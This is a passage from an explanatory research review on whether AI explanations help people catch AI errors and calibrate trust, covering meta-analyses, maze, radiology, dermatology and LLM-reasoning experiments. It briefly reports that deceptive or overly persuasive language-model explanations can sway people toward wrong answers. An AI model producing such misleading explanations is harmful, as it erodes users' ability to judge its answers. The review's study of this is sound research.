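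Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. They suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Such users mainly need help seeing which of the AI's answers are likely to be wrong.

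In another experiment, on hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the people's answers. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of showing complementary performance, whatever explanations it used.

The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who gave a first answer before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer, as Schemmer's rates require, can therefore change the behaviour being measured. Rates measured this way may not hold in a workplace where the advice appears with the case.

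The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is unique, because we cannot tell from the data how likely an answer was to be right before the outcome was known. Guo and colleagues' main analysis assumes the ideal decision-maker can foresee the recorded outcomes, which overstates what anyone could achieve. They also grouped similar cases to get a more cautious estimate, and their conclusions held. The method does not yet cover numerical estimates, where people can settle on a value between their own and the AI's.

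### Testing the mental model

Measures of people's decisions show whether they relied on a system appropriately, but not what they believed about it. Researchers can test those beliefs more directly by asking people to predict the system's answers in new cases, with or without explanations. Schemmer and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues of whether people can learn to predict an AI's behaviour, and report that this ability is associated with more appropriate reliance.

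A person can score well at predicting a system's answers without knowing where it fails. Suppose the system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A user who knows all the right answers and always expects the system to give them will predict it correctly 90 times but miss all 10 errors. A useful test therefore includes plenty of errors and scores users' predictions on them separately.

Predicting a system's output is still only a *proxy task*, a substitute for the decision the system is meant to support. A user may correctly predict that an AI will call a review fake without knowing whether it is fake. The test also makes people study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it and just read the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues warned in a 2020 paper, which Guo and colleagues cite, that both proxy tasks and ratings can be misleading in evaluations of explainable AI.

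### Participants and time

Even experiments with real decisions rarely involve the people who would make them at work. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants were laypeople, mostly crowd workers recruited online for short paid tasks, and seven of the experiments used a simulated AI. In the hotel study, a right answer earned 12 cents on top of a fixed payment, so participants had little reason to study an explanation closely. A radiologist has more at stake and knows enough to notice a flaw in the reasoning, but may also be quicker to dismiss correct advice. Results from crowd workers could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well experts judge when to trust an AI.

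Most experiments also measure reliance in a single session, although people learn about a system by seeing it succeed and fail. Participants in the hotel study were told the right answers to two practice reviews but not to the 16 that counted, so they had little chance to discover where the AI went wrong. An analyst who uses the same system for months may learn where it fails, or may stop checking it. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance changes over time. They also note that the usual measures assume a fixed right answer, which doesn't exist for much of the text language models write.

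## What adding explanations does to decisions on average

An experiment can compare people who use an AI that explains its answers with people who work alone, or with people who use the same AI without explanations. Only the second comparison shows what the explanations add. Suppose radiologists diagnose 75 per cent of scans correctly on their own, 84 per cent with an AI's answers, and 85 per cent when the AI also explains its answers. The AI with explanations improves accuracy by 10 percentage points over working alone, but the explanations add only 1 of those points. A headline about the benefits of explainable AI may give either figure.

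### Pooling the experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 33 experiments from 27 articles into one estimate. Participants chose between predefined answers, and the outcome was the share they got right. Haag included only experiments that put different people in each condition, because someone who has worked with explanations may carry what they learned into the next condition. He excluded proxy tasks, in which people predict the model's answer, and experiments that showed the explanation only after the decision. He also excluded 82 articles that measured people's performance but had no suitable control group.

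Some tasks are harder than others, so Haag put all the results on a common scale, the standardized mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average accuracy with explained AI − average accuracy in the control group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies from person to person. If it is 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.5 means a gain of 5 points. The last column of this table uses a standard deviation of 10 points as an illustration.

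| Comparison | Participants | Average SMD | 95% confidence interval | Gain if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 points |
| Explained AI against AI without explanations | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 points |

If accuracy follows a bell curve in every group, a random person using AI with explanations does better than a random person working alone about 64 per cent of the time, and better than a random person using AI without explanations about 52.5 per cent of the time. If there were no difference, the figure would be 50 per cent. The two estimates draw on partly different experiments, so we can't tell from them exactly how much of the gain comes from the explanations, but most of it clearly comes from the AI's answers.

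An effect of 0.09 is too small for most experiments to detect. By the standard formula, a researcher would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, compared with 58 for an effect of 0.52. Haag's comparisons of AI with and without explanations average about 113 participants each. Even an experiment with 100 people per group would detect an effect of 0.09 only about one time in ten, and the result would then overstate the effect, because estimates below about 0.28 would not be significant. Experiments of this size will therefore often contradict each other by chance.

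This also helps to reconcile Haag's result with an earlier one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer et al., 2022) found that explainable AI improved people's performance, but that explanations had no significant effect compared with the AI's predictions alone. Haag notes that the estimated effect of explanations was about as small as his, and that it probably missed significance because the analysis included only nine articles. Both analyses suggest that explanations add a small benefit on average, at most.

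### Study quality and types of explanation

Haag also rated each experiment's risk of bias with a tool made for medical trials. The rating was low for 17 experiments, "some concerns" for 12 and high for 4. Many researchers did not describe how they assigned people to groups. Some excluded participants after assigning them, or did not publish an analysis plan in advance.

| Risk of bias | Explained AI against no AI | Explained AI against AI without explanations |
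|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.62 (0.34 to 0.91) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| Some concerns | 0.37 (−0.08 to 0.81) | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) |
| High | no experiments | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |

Explanations seemed to add more to the AI's answers in riskier experiments. When Haag removed the high-risk experiments, the average fell from 0.09 to 0.07 and was no longer significant (interval −0.01 to 0.15). In the low-risk experiments it was 0.05, or half a percentage point in the illustration above.

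Four high-risk experiments are weak evidence of a trend, although the difference between the risk levels was larger than chance would easily produce. The comparison with no AI shows no such trend, and the low-risk experiments had the larger effect there. One possible reason is that a true effect near zero is easier to distort. Dropping a few inattentive participants from one group might raise an effect of 0.05 to 0.15, but would hardly change the conclusion about an effect of 0.5. Haag found no statistical sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

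He then compared three types of explanation, again with the AI's answers alone as the control. Explanations that show how much each feature mattered, such as those from LIME and SHAP, had an average effect of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19). The average was 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) for examples and −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) for counterfactuals. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance, and Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance. This conclusion is a little too strong, because the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include both a harm and a benefit larger than the overall average, so one type may be better than another.

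Nearly all the experiments used post-hoc explanations, so the averages provide little evidence about additive models, small trees and other models that people can read directly. Haag also could not test whether the AI's accuracy or the fidelity of the explanations made a difference, because too few experiments reported them. The missing accuracy figures matter a good deal because the effect of following an AI more often depends on how often it is right.

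An average effect near zero can also hide changes in behaviour. Explanations can lead people to accept more right advice and more wrong advice, and the gains and losses can cancel out. The average would also be near zero if people ignored the explanations.

### A pricing task with opposing effects

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for opposing effects of explanations in one experiment. They had 200 people classify prices online with the help of an AI, and varied whether people saw which features had influenced each recommendation. They counted how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

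People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Greater perceived transparency was directly linked to fewer switches to wrong advice. But it was also linked to a stronger belief that the AI was competent and a greater tendency to hold it responsible for the decision, and both of these were linked to more switches to wrong advice. The researchers found no comparable effects on switches to right advice.

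Statisticians call this pattern *competitive mediation*, and it can occur whether an explanation helps or harms overall. Suppose, hypothetically, that an explanation directly lowers the rate of switching to wrong advice by 6 percentage points, while the extra trust and the shift in responsibility raise it by 8. Users would then make 2 more bad switches in every hundred chances. If the indirect effect were only 4 points, they would make 2 fewer. In either case, the pattern suggests that a designer could improve the result by making it clear that the user is still responsible for the decision.

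DARPA's psychologists expected explanations to help users understand where a system fails, and trust to follow from that understanding. Here, trust seems to have grown because the system appeared open, which it does whether a particular recommendation is right or wrong. Matschak and colleagues have in mind workplaces where people make many similar decisions, with little at stake in each and little feedback. In such workplaces, it is tempting to decide once that the AI is good and stop checking.

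The evidence for these links is weaker than the evidence for the first step. The researchers varied only whether participants saw explanations, not how transparent or competent the AI seemed, so the later links are correlations. A person inclined to follow advice may also rate the adviser as more competent. Telling some participants that they alone would answer for the result would test the part about responsibility more directly.

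Haag describes a related 2023 finding by Bauer and colleagues that explanations in an investment task changed how much weight people gave to different pieces of information, and sometimes made their decisions worse. People had clearly taken in the explanations, so the usual complaint that users ignore them does not apply here.

### Reading brain scans

A trial with clinicians gave more favourable evidence. Yesil Science's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026) reported in October that the trial had been published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 novices (other doctors or medical trainees) looked for bleeding inside the skull on head scans. Each read 50 cases under three conditions: without AI, with the AI's answer, and with the answer plus annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80 per cent of cases.

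*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes what appears to be the same trial. The participants came from ten countries and read every case in three separate sessions, in random order. This design compares each clinician with himself or herself, so differences in skill matter less than in most of the experiments that Haag pooled. Haag excluded designs of this kind because a clinician may remember a scan or learn from an earlier session. Randomizing the order spreads these effects across the conditions but does not remove them.

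The Yesil Science report gives an odds ratio of 1.84 (1.49 to 2.28) for a correct diagnosis when clinicians received correct AI advice with annotations, compared with no advice. If clinicians get 75 per cent of cases right without help, their odds of being right are 3 to 1. Multiplying these by 1.84 gives 5.5 to 1, or about 85 per cent. Correct advice without annotations would presumably help too, so the odds ratio does not isolate the effect of the explanation. It also leaves out the cases in which the AI was wrong.

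Gaube and colleagues report that explained advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on harder cases in which there was a bleed. This is plausible because an annotation can draw a clinician's eye to a faint bleed they would otherwise miss. Clinicians also rated annotated advice as more useful than basic advice, by 0.12 points on the rating scale, but usefulness ratings are weak evidence of better diagnoses. With correct annotated advice, clinicians took 1.8 seconds less per scan than they did without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

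Both accounts stress that clinicians lost more by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. The mix of cases probably explains part of this. The AI was right on 40 of the 50 scans and wrong on 10, so clinicians had four times as many chances to under-rely as to over-rely. Suppose they rejected 10 per cent of the right answers and accepted 30 per cent of the wrong ones. They would make 4 errors of under-reliance and only 3 of over-reliance, even though they were three times as likely to accept a wrong answer as to reject a right one. For a hospital whose AI is right 80 per cent of the time, under-reliance would still be the bigger problem. Over-reliance could become the bigger one if the AI did worse on the hospital's own patients.

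*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, an earlier experiment, had a similar result for correct advice. The researchers recruited 117 doctors in internal and emergency medicine and 106 radiologists, fewer than the 128 planned for each group. The analysis covered only six patient cases, and the radiologists got most of them right anyway, so advice could do little to improve their accuracy. As in nearly all of this research, the participants knew that no real patient depended on their answers.

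### Laypeople, clinicians and the form of an explanation

The effect of an explanation seems to depend on who receives it. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease by researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia. Laypeople judged whether moles were cancerous, and clinicians listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions. Both groups saw the model's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heatmap or an explanation written by a language model.

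Every kind of explanation made laypeople more accurate, mostly because they deferred to the AI. Deferring to an accurate AI improves accuracy on its own, so this gain doesn't show that they learned to spot its mistakes. Explanations from the language model were especially persuasive and raised people's confidence even when the prediction was wrong. People often found vague, generic reasons more convincing than specific ones. Clinicians resisted wrong advice better than laypeople and did best when they saw only the prediction.

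These results don't establish that explanations help novices and hinder experts, because the two groups did different tasks. A yes-or-no judgement about a mole leaves more room for simple deference than a list of possible diagnoses does. The brain-scan trial gave experts and novices the same task, and annotations seem to have helped rather than hindered. An annotation on a scan is also a very different kind of explanation from a paragraph written by a language model.

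The form of an explanation can matter even when the same kind of system writes it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) studied how physicians use such explanations. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press report on the results, radiologists were most accurate, and relied on the model more appropriately, when it set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a differential diagnosis, which is a list of candidate conditions, even though doctors use this format every day. Haag groups explanations by the kind of information they contain, so his categories are too broad to pick up a difference like this.

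### The case for giving up on explanations

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), written by nearly fifty researchers, argues that researchers should stop trying to fix post-hoc explanations of deep networks and language models. It says the field rests on two paradoxes, two conceptual confusions and five false assumptions, and that further reform may only add to the confusion. The paper disputes that these explanations will calibrate users' trust. It leaves aside models that people can read directly, and accepts that explanation tools can help developers find bugs.

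They rely partly on Rudin's point that an explanation cannot match a whole black box perfectly. They argue that any explanation a user actually needs is therefore either unfaithful or of unknown fidelity, so trust based on it may rest on something false. They also cite Hoffman's review of 34 explainable systems published between 2019 and 2021, which sorted explanations into seven categories, from basic surface features to interactive adaptation. Interactive adaptation helps people most in making sense of a system, but developers use it least. Chat-based language models have since made interactive explanations much easier to offer, but the models' persuasiveness in the skin experiments suggests that conversation alone is not enough.

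Instead of explanations, Afroogh and colleagues want experts to check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify how well it performs. People could then rely on the system because of its record, as they rely on many medicines without knowing how they work.

This would help a hospital decide whether to buy a system, but it would help less with a particular scan. A radiologist cannot tell from a certificate of 80 per cent accuracy which 10 of 50 answers are wrong, and the real outcomes may arrive too late for the patient. Someone still has to check individual answers, and an annotation showing where the supposed bleed is can make that quicker even if it does not reveal how the network found it. The critics' argument about fidelity is therefore stronger against using explanations as a basis for trust than against using them to decide what to check.

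Haag's averages support the critics up to a point, since an effect of 0.05 to 0.09 is small after a decade of work. But Haag thinks the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task. This idea comes from *cognitive fit theory*, which Vessey proposed in 1991. When the form of the information does not suit the problem, people have to work to translate it. A counterfactual might suit a loan applicant who wants to know what to change, but slow down someone who has to sort pictures quickly. On this view, an average over many tasks mixes good fits with bad ones, so we shouldn't expect it to describe either.

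The results on radiologists and skin disease lend this some support, but Haag's figures support it less. About half of the variation among his 68 comparisons of explained and unexplained AI was more than chance would produce. When he removed the five most unusual comparisons, that share fell to 15 per cent, while the average hardly changed, at 0.10. If conditions mattered a great deal across the literature, the other 63 comparisons should differ more than they do.

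Haag did not measure how well the explanations fitted their tasks. He used the theory to interpret existing results, and almost any disappointing average can be attributed to hidden conditions afterwards. The reply may still be right. Small experiments are so noisy that moderate differences between them are hard to see, and the five outliers may be the cases in which an explanation fitted its task unusually well or badly. Most of the experiments may also have failed to vary the conditions that matter. A proper test would name the condition beforehand and vary it within one experiment, with the same AI and the same cases.

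## When explanations help people catch errors

Whether an explanation helps people catch errors may depend partly on how hard the AI's answer is to check, a condition that researchers have named in advance and varied within experiments. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people often follow wrong advice because checking it is not worth the effort. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than working it out. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as the task, people will tend to do the task alone or accept the answer unchecked.

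Other researchers had attributed over-reliance to mental habits, such as anchoring on the first answer a person sees. If over-reliance is a choice instead, it should change when the effort or reward changes.

### Weighing effort against reward

A person with an AI's answer and an explanation can accept the answer, solve the problem alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. Each strategy has a value:

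value = reward × chance of being right − effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this comparison in words, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose someone has to find the way out of a maze with help from an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. A right answer is worth 50 pence, and anyone who solves the maze or checks the AI's answer gets it right. Solving an easy maze takes effort worth 2 pence, and solving a hard one takes 20. Checking the AI's path takes effort worth 2 pence if the path is highlighted and 12 if it is given as written directions. One check in five reveals an error, and the person then has to solve the maze as well. Checking a highlighted path through a hard maze is therefore worth 50 − 2 − 0.2 × 20 = 44 pence.

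| Situation | Accept the answer | Solve alone | Check the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 40 | 48 | 47.6 |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 40 | 30 | 44 |
| Hard maze, written directions | 40 | 30 | 34 |
| Hard maze, written directions, double reward | 80 | 80 | 84 |

On the easy maze, solving it alone is about as good as checking the path, so people should catch the AI's errors with or without an explanation. On the hard maze, accepting the AI's answer is the best choice without an explanation, but a highlighted path makes checking the better choice. Written directions take too much work to follow for 50 pence, but are worth following for a pound.

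### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions by giving mazes to 731 people recruited online. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named one as the way out. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. The explanation showed the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

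The first experiment used easy, medium and hard mazes on grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Without explanations, people over-relied on the AI more on the medium mazes than on the easy ones. Highlighting the route made no difference on easy mazes and reduced over-reliance on hard ones, as predicted. The researchers had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes but did not find one. They could not tell from the theory in advance how hard a task has to be before an explanation helps.

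In the second experiment, some people got written directions such as "left, up, right" instead of a highlighted route. They over-relied more than people who saw the route, and about as much as people with no explanation. In the third, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors even easier to spot. Over-reliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw this version. In the fourth, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced over-reliance.

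The last experiment measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. They repeatedly chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. This supports the theory because it measures the value of an explanation separately from over-reliance. The two measures don't match perfectly, though. People valued explanations more on medium mazes than on easy ones, but explanations hadn't reduced over-reliance on either in the first experiment. They may have valued the time saved on mazes the AI got right.

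These explanations were also unusually good because a wrong route always crossed a wall. But the heatmap for a wrong diagnosis can look normal, and Vasconcelos and colleagues note that users cannot necessarily tell from methods such as SHAP whether an answer is right.

### Which explanations allow checking

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations produce complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They compare mazes to mathematical problems that are slow to solve but whose solutions are quick to check.

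Two explanations can look alike but differ in whether they let the reader check the AI's answer. Suppose an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can quickly confirm the answer by reading that sentence. Suppose instead that an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The reader learns why the AI chose that label but not whether it is right, because the rest of the review may call the film terrible.

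Feature contributions usually have the same limitation as the highlighted praise. They can expose a glaring fault, such as a lung cancer classifier relying on a mark outside the lung. But an AI often makes a mistake for a believable reason, and then the explanation doesn't reveal the mistake. The AI can also be right despite a faulty explanation, and then the user may reject a correct answer or, at best, has to solve the problem from scratch. No explanation can fully settle a question about the future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend.

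Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. People and AI together did better than either alone in all five comparisons where it did, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the AI's answer and a confidence score had achieved this without any explanation. This clear split would help explain Haag's average effect of close to zero. But Fok and Weld were sorting published results, and it is often debatable whether an explanation allows checking, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

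Even a poor AI can be useful if people can check its answers. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI classifies 10 per cent of images correctly and its user classifies 80 per cent correctly. If the user can always tell when the AI is right, and otherwise decides alone, the pair will get 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82 per cent right. A route through a maze or a valid proof allows this kind of checking, even if it does not show how the AI found the answer.

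### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations on two very different tasks. In the first experiment, 27 master's students solved up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a text written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could change their answer each time.

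| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

When results for the two kinds of explanation were pooled, the explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. In a separate analysis of cases where the AI was wrong, people were right 33.7 per cent of the time both before and after seeing the explanation, so the explanations did not help them notice errors.

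The second experiment divided 100 students into five groups of 20. Each student solved ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. Students working alone got 24.6 per cent right, and those with AI support got 53.5 to 60.5 per cent. No addition to the AI's answer improved accuracy significantly. Students who read text explanations corrected only 16.2 per cent of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer. Overall, the supported groups did not differ significantly in the share of errors they corrected (p = .055), so the differences may be due to chance. However, with 20 students per group and four AI errors per student, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Cohen and colleagues did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed.

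The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, answered ten questions each, and the AI was right on six.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
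| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group that saw the language model's explanations beat the AI's accuracy of 60 per cent. This group was 24 percentage points more accurate than the students who saw only the AI's answer, with 16 points coming from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Even so, it left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. The lead in accuracy was clearly significant despite the small groups. The evidence on error recovery is less certain because the paper reports identical test results for recovery and accuracy, one of which may be a copying mistake.

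The effort needed to check an explanation plausibly accounts for the contrast between the tasks. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, a reader has to translate the words back into shapes, whereas an explanation of a logic question uses the same language as the question. The language model, ChatGPT-5, also wrote a sentence or two about each possible answer, so readers could compare them. Fok and Weld had predicted a similar benefit for mazes. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, they expect a path to one exit to help little, but the shortest paths to all three to help a great deal.

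Other details fit this account less well. The experts' explanations were also short and in plain language, yet they helped much less. The account had also been used to explain the opposite result, when Bansal and colleagues found that explanations of LSAT questions did not help people. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that those explanations were too complicated, and Fok and Weld classed them as not allowing verification. Because the account can explain both success and failure afterwards, testing it requires a separate measure of checking effort. ChatGPT-5's explanations may have been easier to check, but Cohen and colleagues did not report such a measure. Their puzzle and logic experiments also used different models and different kinds of explanation, so the task may not have caused the difference in results.

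### Stated confidence

A confidence score can show when an answer is worth checking, though it doesn't make checking easier. In the hard maze example, solving the maze alone is worth 30 pence. Accepting an answer is worth 47.5 pence if it is 95 per cent likely to be right, but only 25 pence if it is 50 per cent likely.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) used a task in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In the first experiment, 72 people used facts such as age and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some also saw a confidence score, which gave the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people. The scores helped people match their trust to the reliability of each prediction, but did not make the joint decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues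 suggest that people also need knowledge that the AI lacks. Rejecting an uncertain prediction does not help if the person's own guess is just as likely to be wrong.

In one study, showing people how much each feature contributed to a prediction had no noticeable effect on how well they calibrated their trust. The researchers had hoped that these explanations would reveal uncertain cases, because in those cases no feature would stand out as a strong reason for the prediction.

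Confidence scores can also be misleading. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers a very high probability, and students who saw its probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answer. On the visual puzzles, the probabilities contained useful information that students did not fully use. Cohen and colleagues tested a rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities differed by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule would have got 69.5 per cent right, compared with the students' 60.5 per cent. This calculation reused the answers of 20 students, so the rule still needs testing on new people.

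### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs, called *cognitive forcing*, in 2021. The system might ask people to answer before they see the AI's advice, or make them wait for it. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs reduced over-reliance, but people also followed correct advice less often. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

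The cost-benefit account predicts the drop in over-reliance, because delays and extra steps reduce the advantage of accepting an answer unchecked. But they don't help people judge whether the answer is right, which may be why people also rejected more good advice. Fok and Weld suggest combining the designs with explanations that people can check quickly, which might reduce the extra time and effort the designs require.

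The dislike matters outside the laboratory because people there can often avoid a system that annoys them. A designer who chose the version users rated most satisfying would have chosen one that let more errors through.

### Sources, evidence and warnings

Many AI search tools link to their sources so that people can check the answers. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, describe an earlier question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers if the AI listed sources. Participants opened sources only 22 to 28 per cent of the time, so easier checking cannot fully explain the improvement. Warren and colleagues suggest that the credibility of the sources mattered more. They also cite evidence that people over-rely less on an AI when something draws their attention to inconsistencies in its output.

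In their own experiment, 208 people each judged an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Two documents containing the evidence were available in the same window, with their sources' names removed. In early trials without a time limit, people had focused on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore gave people five minutes per claim and asked them whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, instead of whether the claim was true.

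Participants considered the documents the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This is how people should behave if reading a short explanation is a quick first check and reading the documents is a slower second one. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. Because everyone had access to the documents, the experiment cannot show how many errors the documents helped people catch.

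General warnings give people much less information they can use to catch errors. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK rated an AI's predictions about skin lesions. One group learned beforehand that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. This group rated individual predictions differently from people given little information, but the warning had an inconsistent effect on calibration and no clear effect on overall trust in the system.

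People's trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because the researchers did not show them the correct diagnoses. A warning that photographs can mislead the AI doesn't show which predictions are wrong, so the checking-cost account would predict little benefit. The study supports this account only weakly, because participants gave ratings and never had to decide whether to follow the AI's advice.

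### Persuasive and deceptive explanations

The account is harder to reconcile with explanations that change people's decisions without helping them check anything. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Some people saw only predictions from the language model GPT-4o, and others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

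Contrary to the researchers' expectations, more persuasive explanations did not make people follow the AI more often or decide less accurately. Accuracy was about the same in every group, and the neutral explanations produced the clearest increase in reliance. The extremely persuasive explanations made people slower to decide, and their exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off.

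A follow-up analysis suggests why greater reliance on the AI did not improve accuracy, even though the AI was right about 70 per cent of the time. With explanations, people followed more of its predictions, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. An explanation of why a student will probably pass cannot establish that she did, so it is unsurprising that the explanations did not help people catch errors. But the difficulty of checking does not explain why people accepted more errors, since written directions that were hard to follow had left over-reliance unchanged in the maze experiments. Apparently, a fluent explanation can make an answer more convincing even when people cannot use it to check that answer.

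Marusich and colleagues wrote prompts that asked for an honest case for the model's own prediction. They cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. In the mazes, a wrong explanation helped people because it exposed the wrong answer, but a wrong explanation written to sound convincing can mislead them.

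### Formats for written reasoning

Language models can set out their reasoning in many ways, and some may make mistakes easier to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 participants:

- a direct answer with little or no reasoning;
- a chain of steps;
- a chain chosen by a vote among several attempts, with a score showing how far they agreed;
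- a plan followed by its execution;
- a series of smaller problems, solved in order;
- a general template applied to the problem.

The problems came from tests of arithmetic, factual questions and logic. GPT-5 wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only 27 problems that it had solved correctly in every format, so differences in its accuracy could not affect the comparison. They then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 solutions. Participants had to find the error and say what kind it was.

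People preferred the formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a simple chain of steps. With the preferred formats, they more often marked correct solutions as wrong, and they reported high trust but little willingness to check. This agrees with the report that radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step.

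One possible reason is that readers can check a simple chain one step at a time, whereas they have to compare a plan with the steps that carry it out. Lim and colleagues suggest that extra structure can hide errors or draw attention to the wrong place. The planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, since each solution had only one and the researchers had made sure it could be located. For factual questions, they planted errors in only two of the six formats, so the comparison of all six uses only arithmetic and logic questions. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that people could check more easily, but in this study the same model wrote in every format, so presentation alone seems to have made a difference.

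The findings also complicate the maze experiments, in which people gave up more credits for explanations that made errors easier to spot. A highlighted route is obviously easier to follow than a list of directions, but with written reasoning, people preferred formats in which they were worse at finding mistakes. If people misjudge how easy an explanation is to check, they may misdirect their effort even when they sensibly weigh that effort against its benefits.

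## Supervising automated systems while they run

In most of the experiments so far, people received one answer at a time and decided whether to accept it. An operator like those in DARPA's autonomy test area has to decide which tasks to leave to a machine, watch several machines at once and step in when one goes wrong. She may have to hand over a task before there is any output to check. She may also notice a fault late. If she watches five drones in turn for a minute each, a drone that develops a fault just after she looks away flies on for four minutes before she sees the fault.

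Supervisors can make what Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, call errors of commission and omission. An operator makes an error of commission by following a wrong instruction, and an error of omission by doing nothing because no alarm sounded, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did while their ship drifted off course.

Armed forces want one operator to supervise several vehicles because this saves staff. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, lists the risks: the operator may lose track of what is happening, stop checking the vehicles or lose the skill to take over from them.

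### Three levels of transparency

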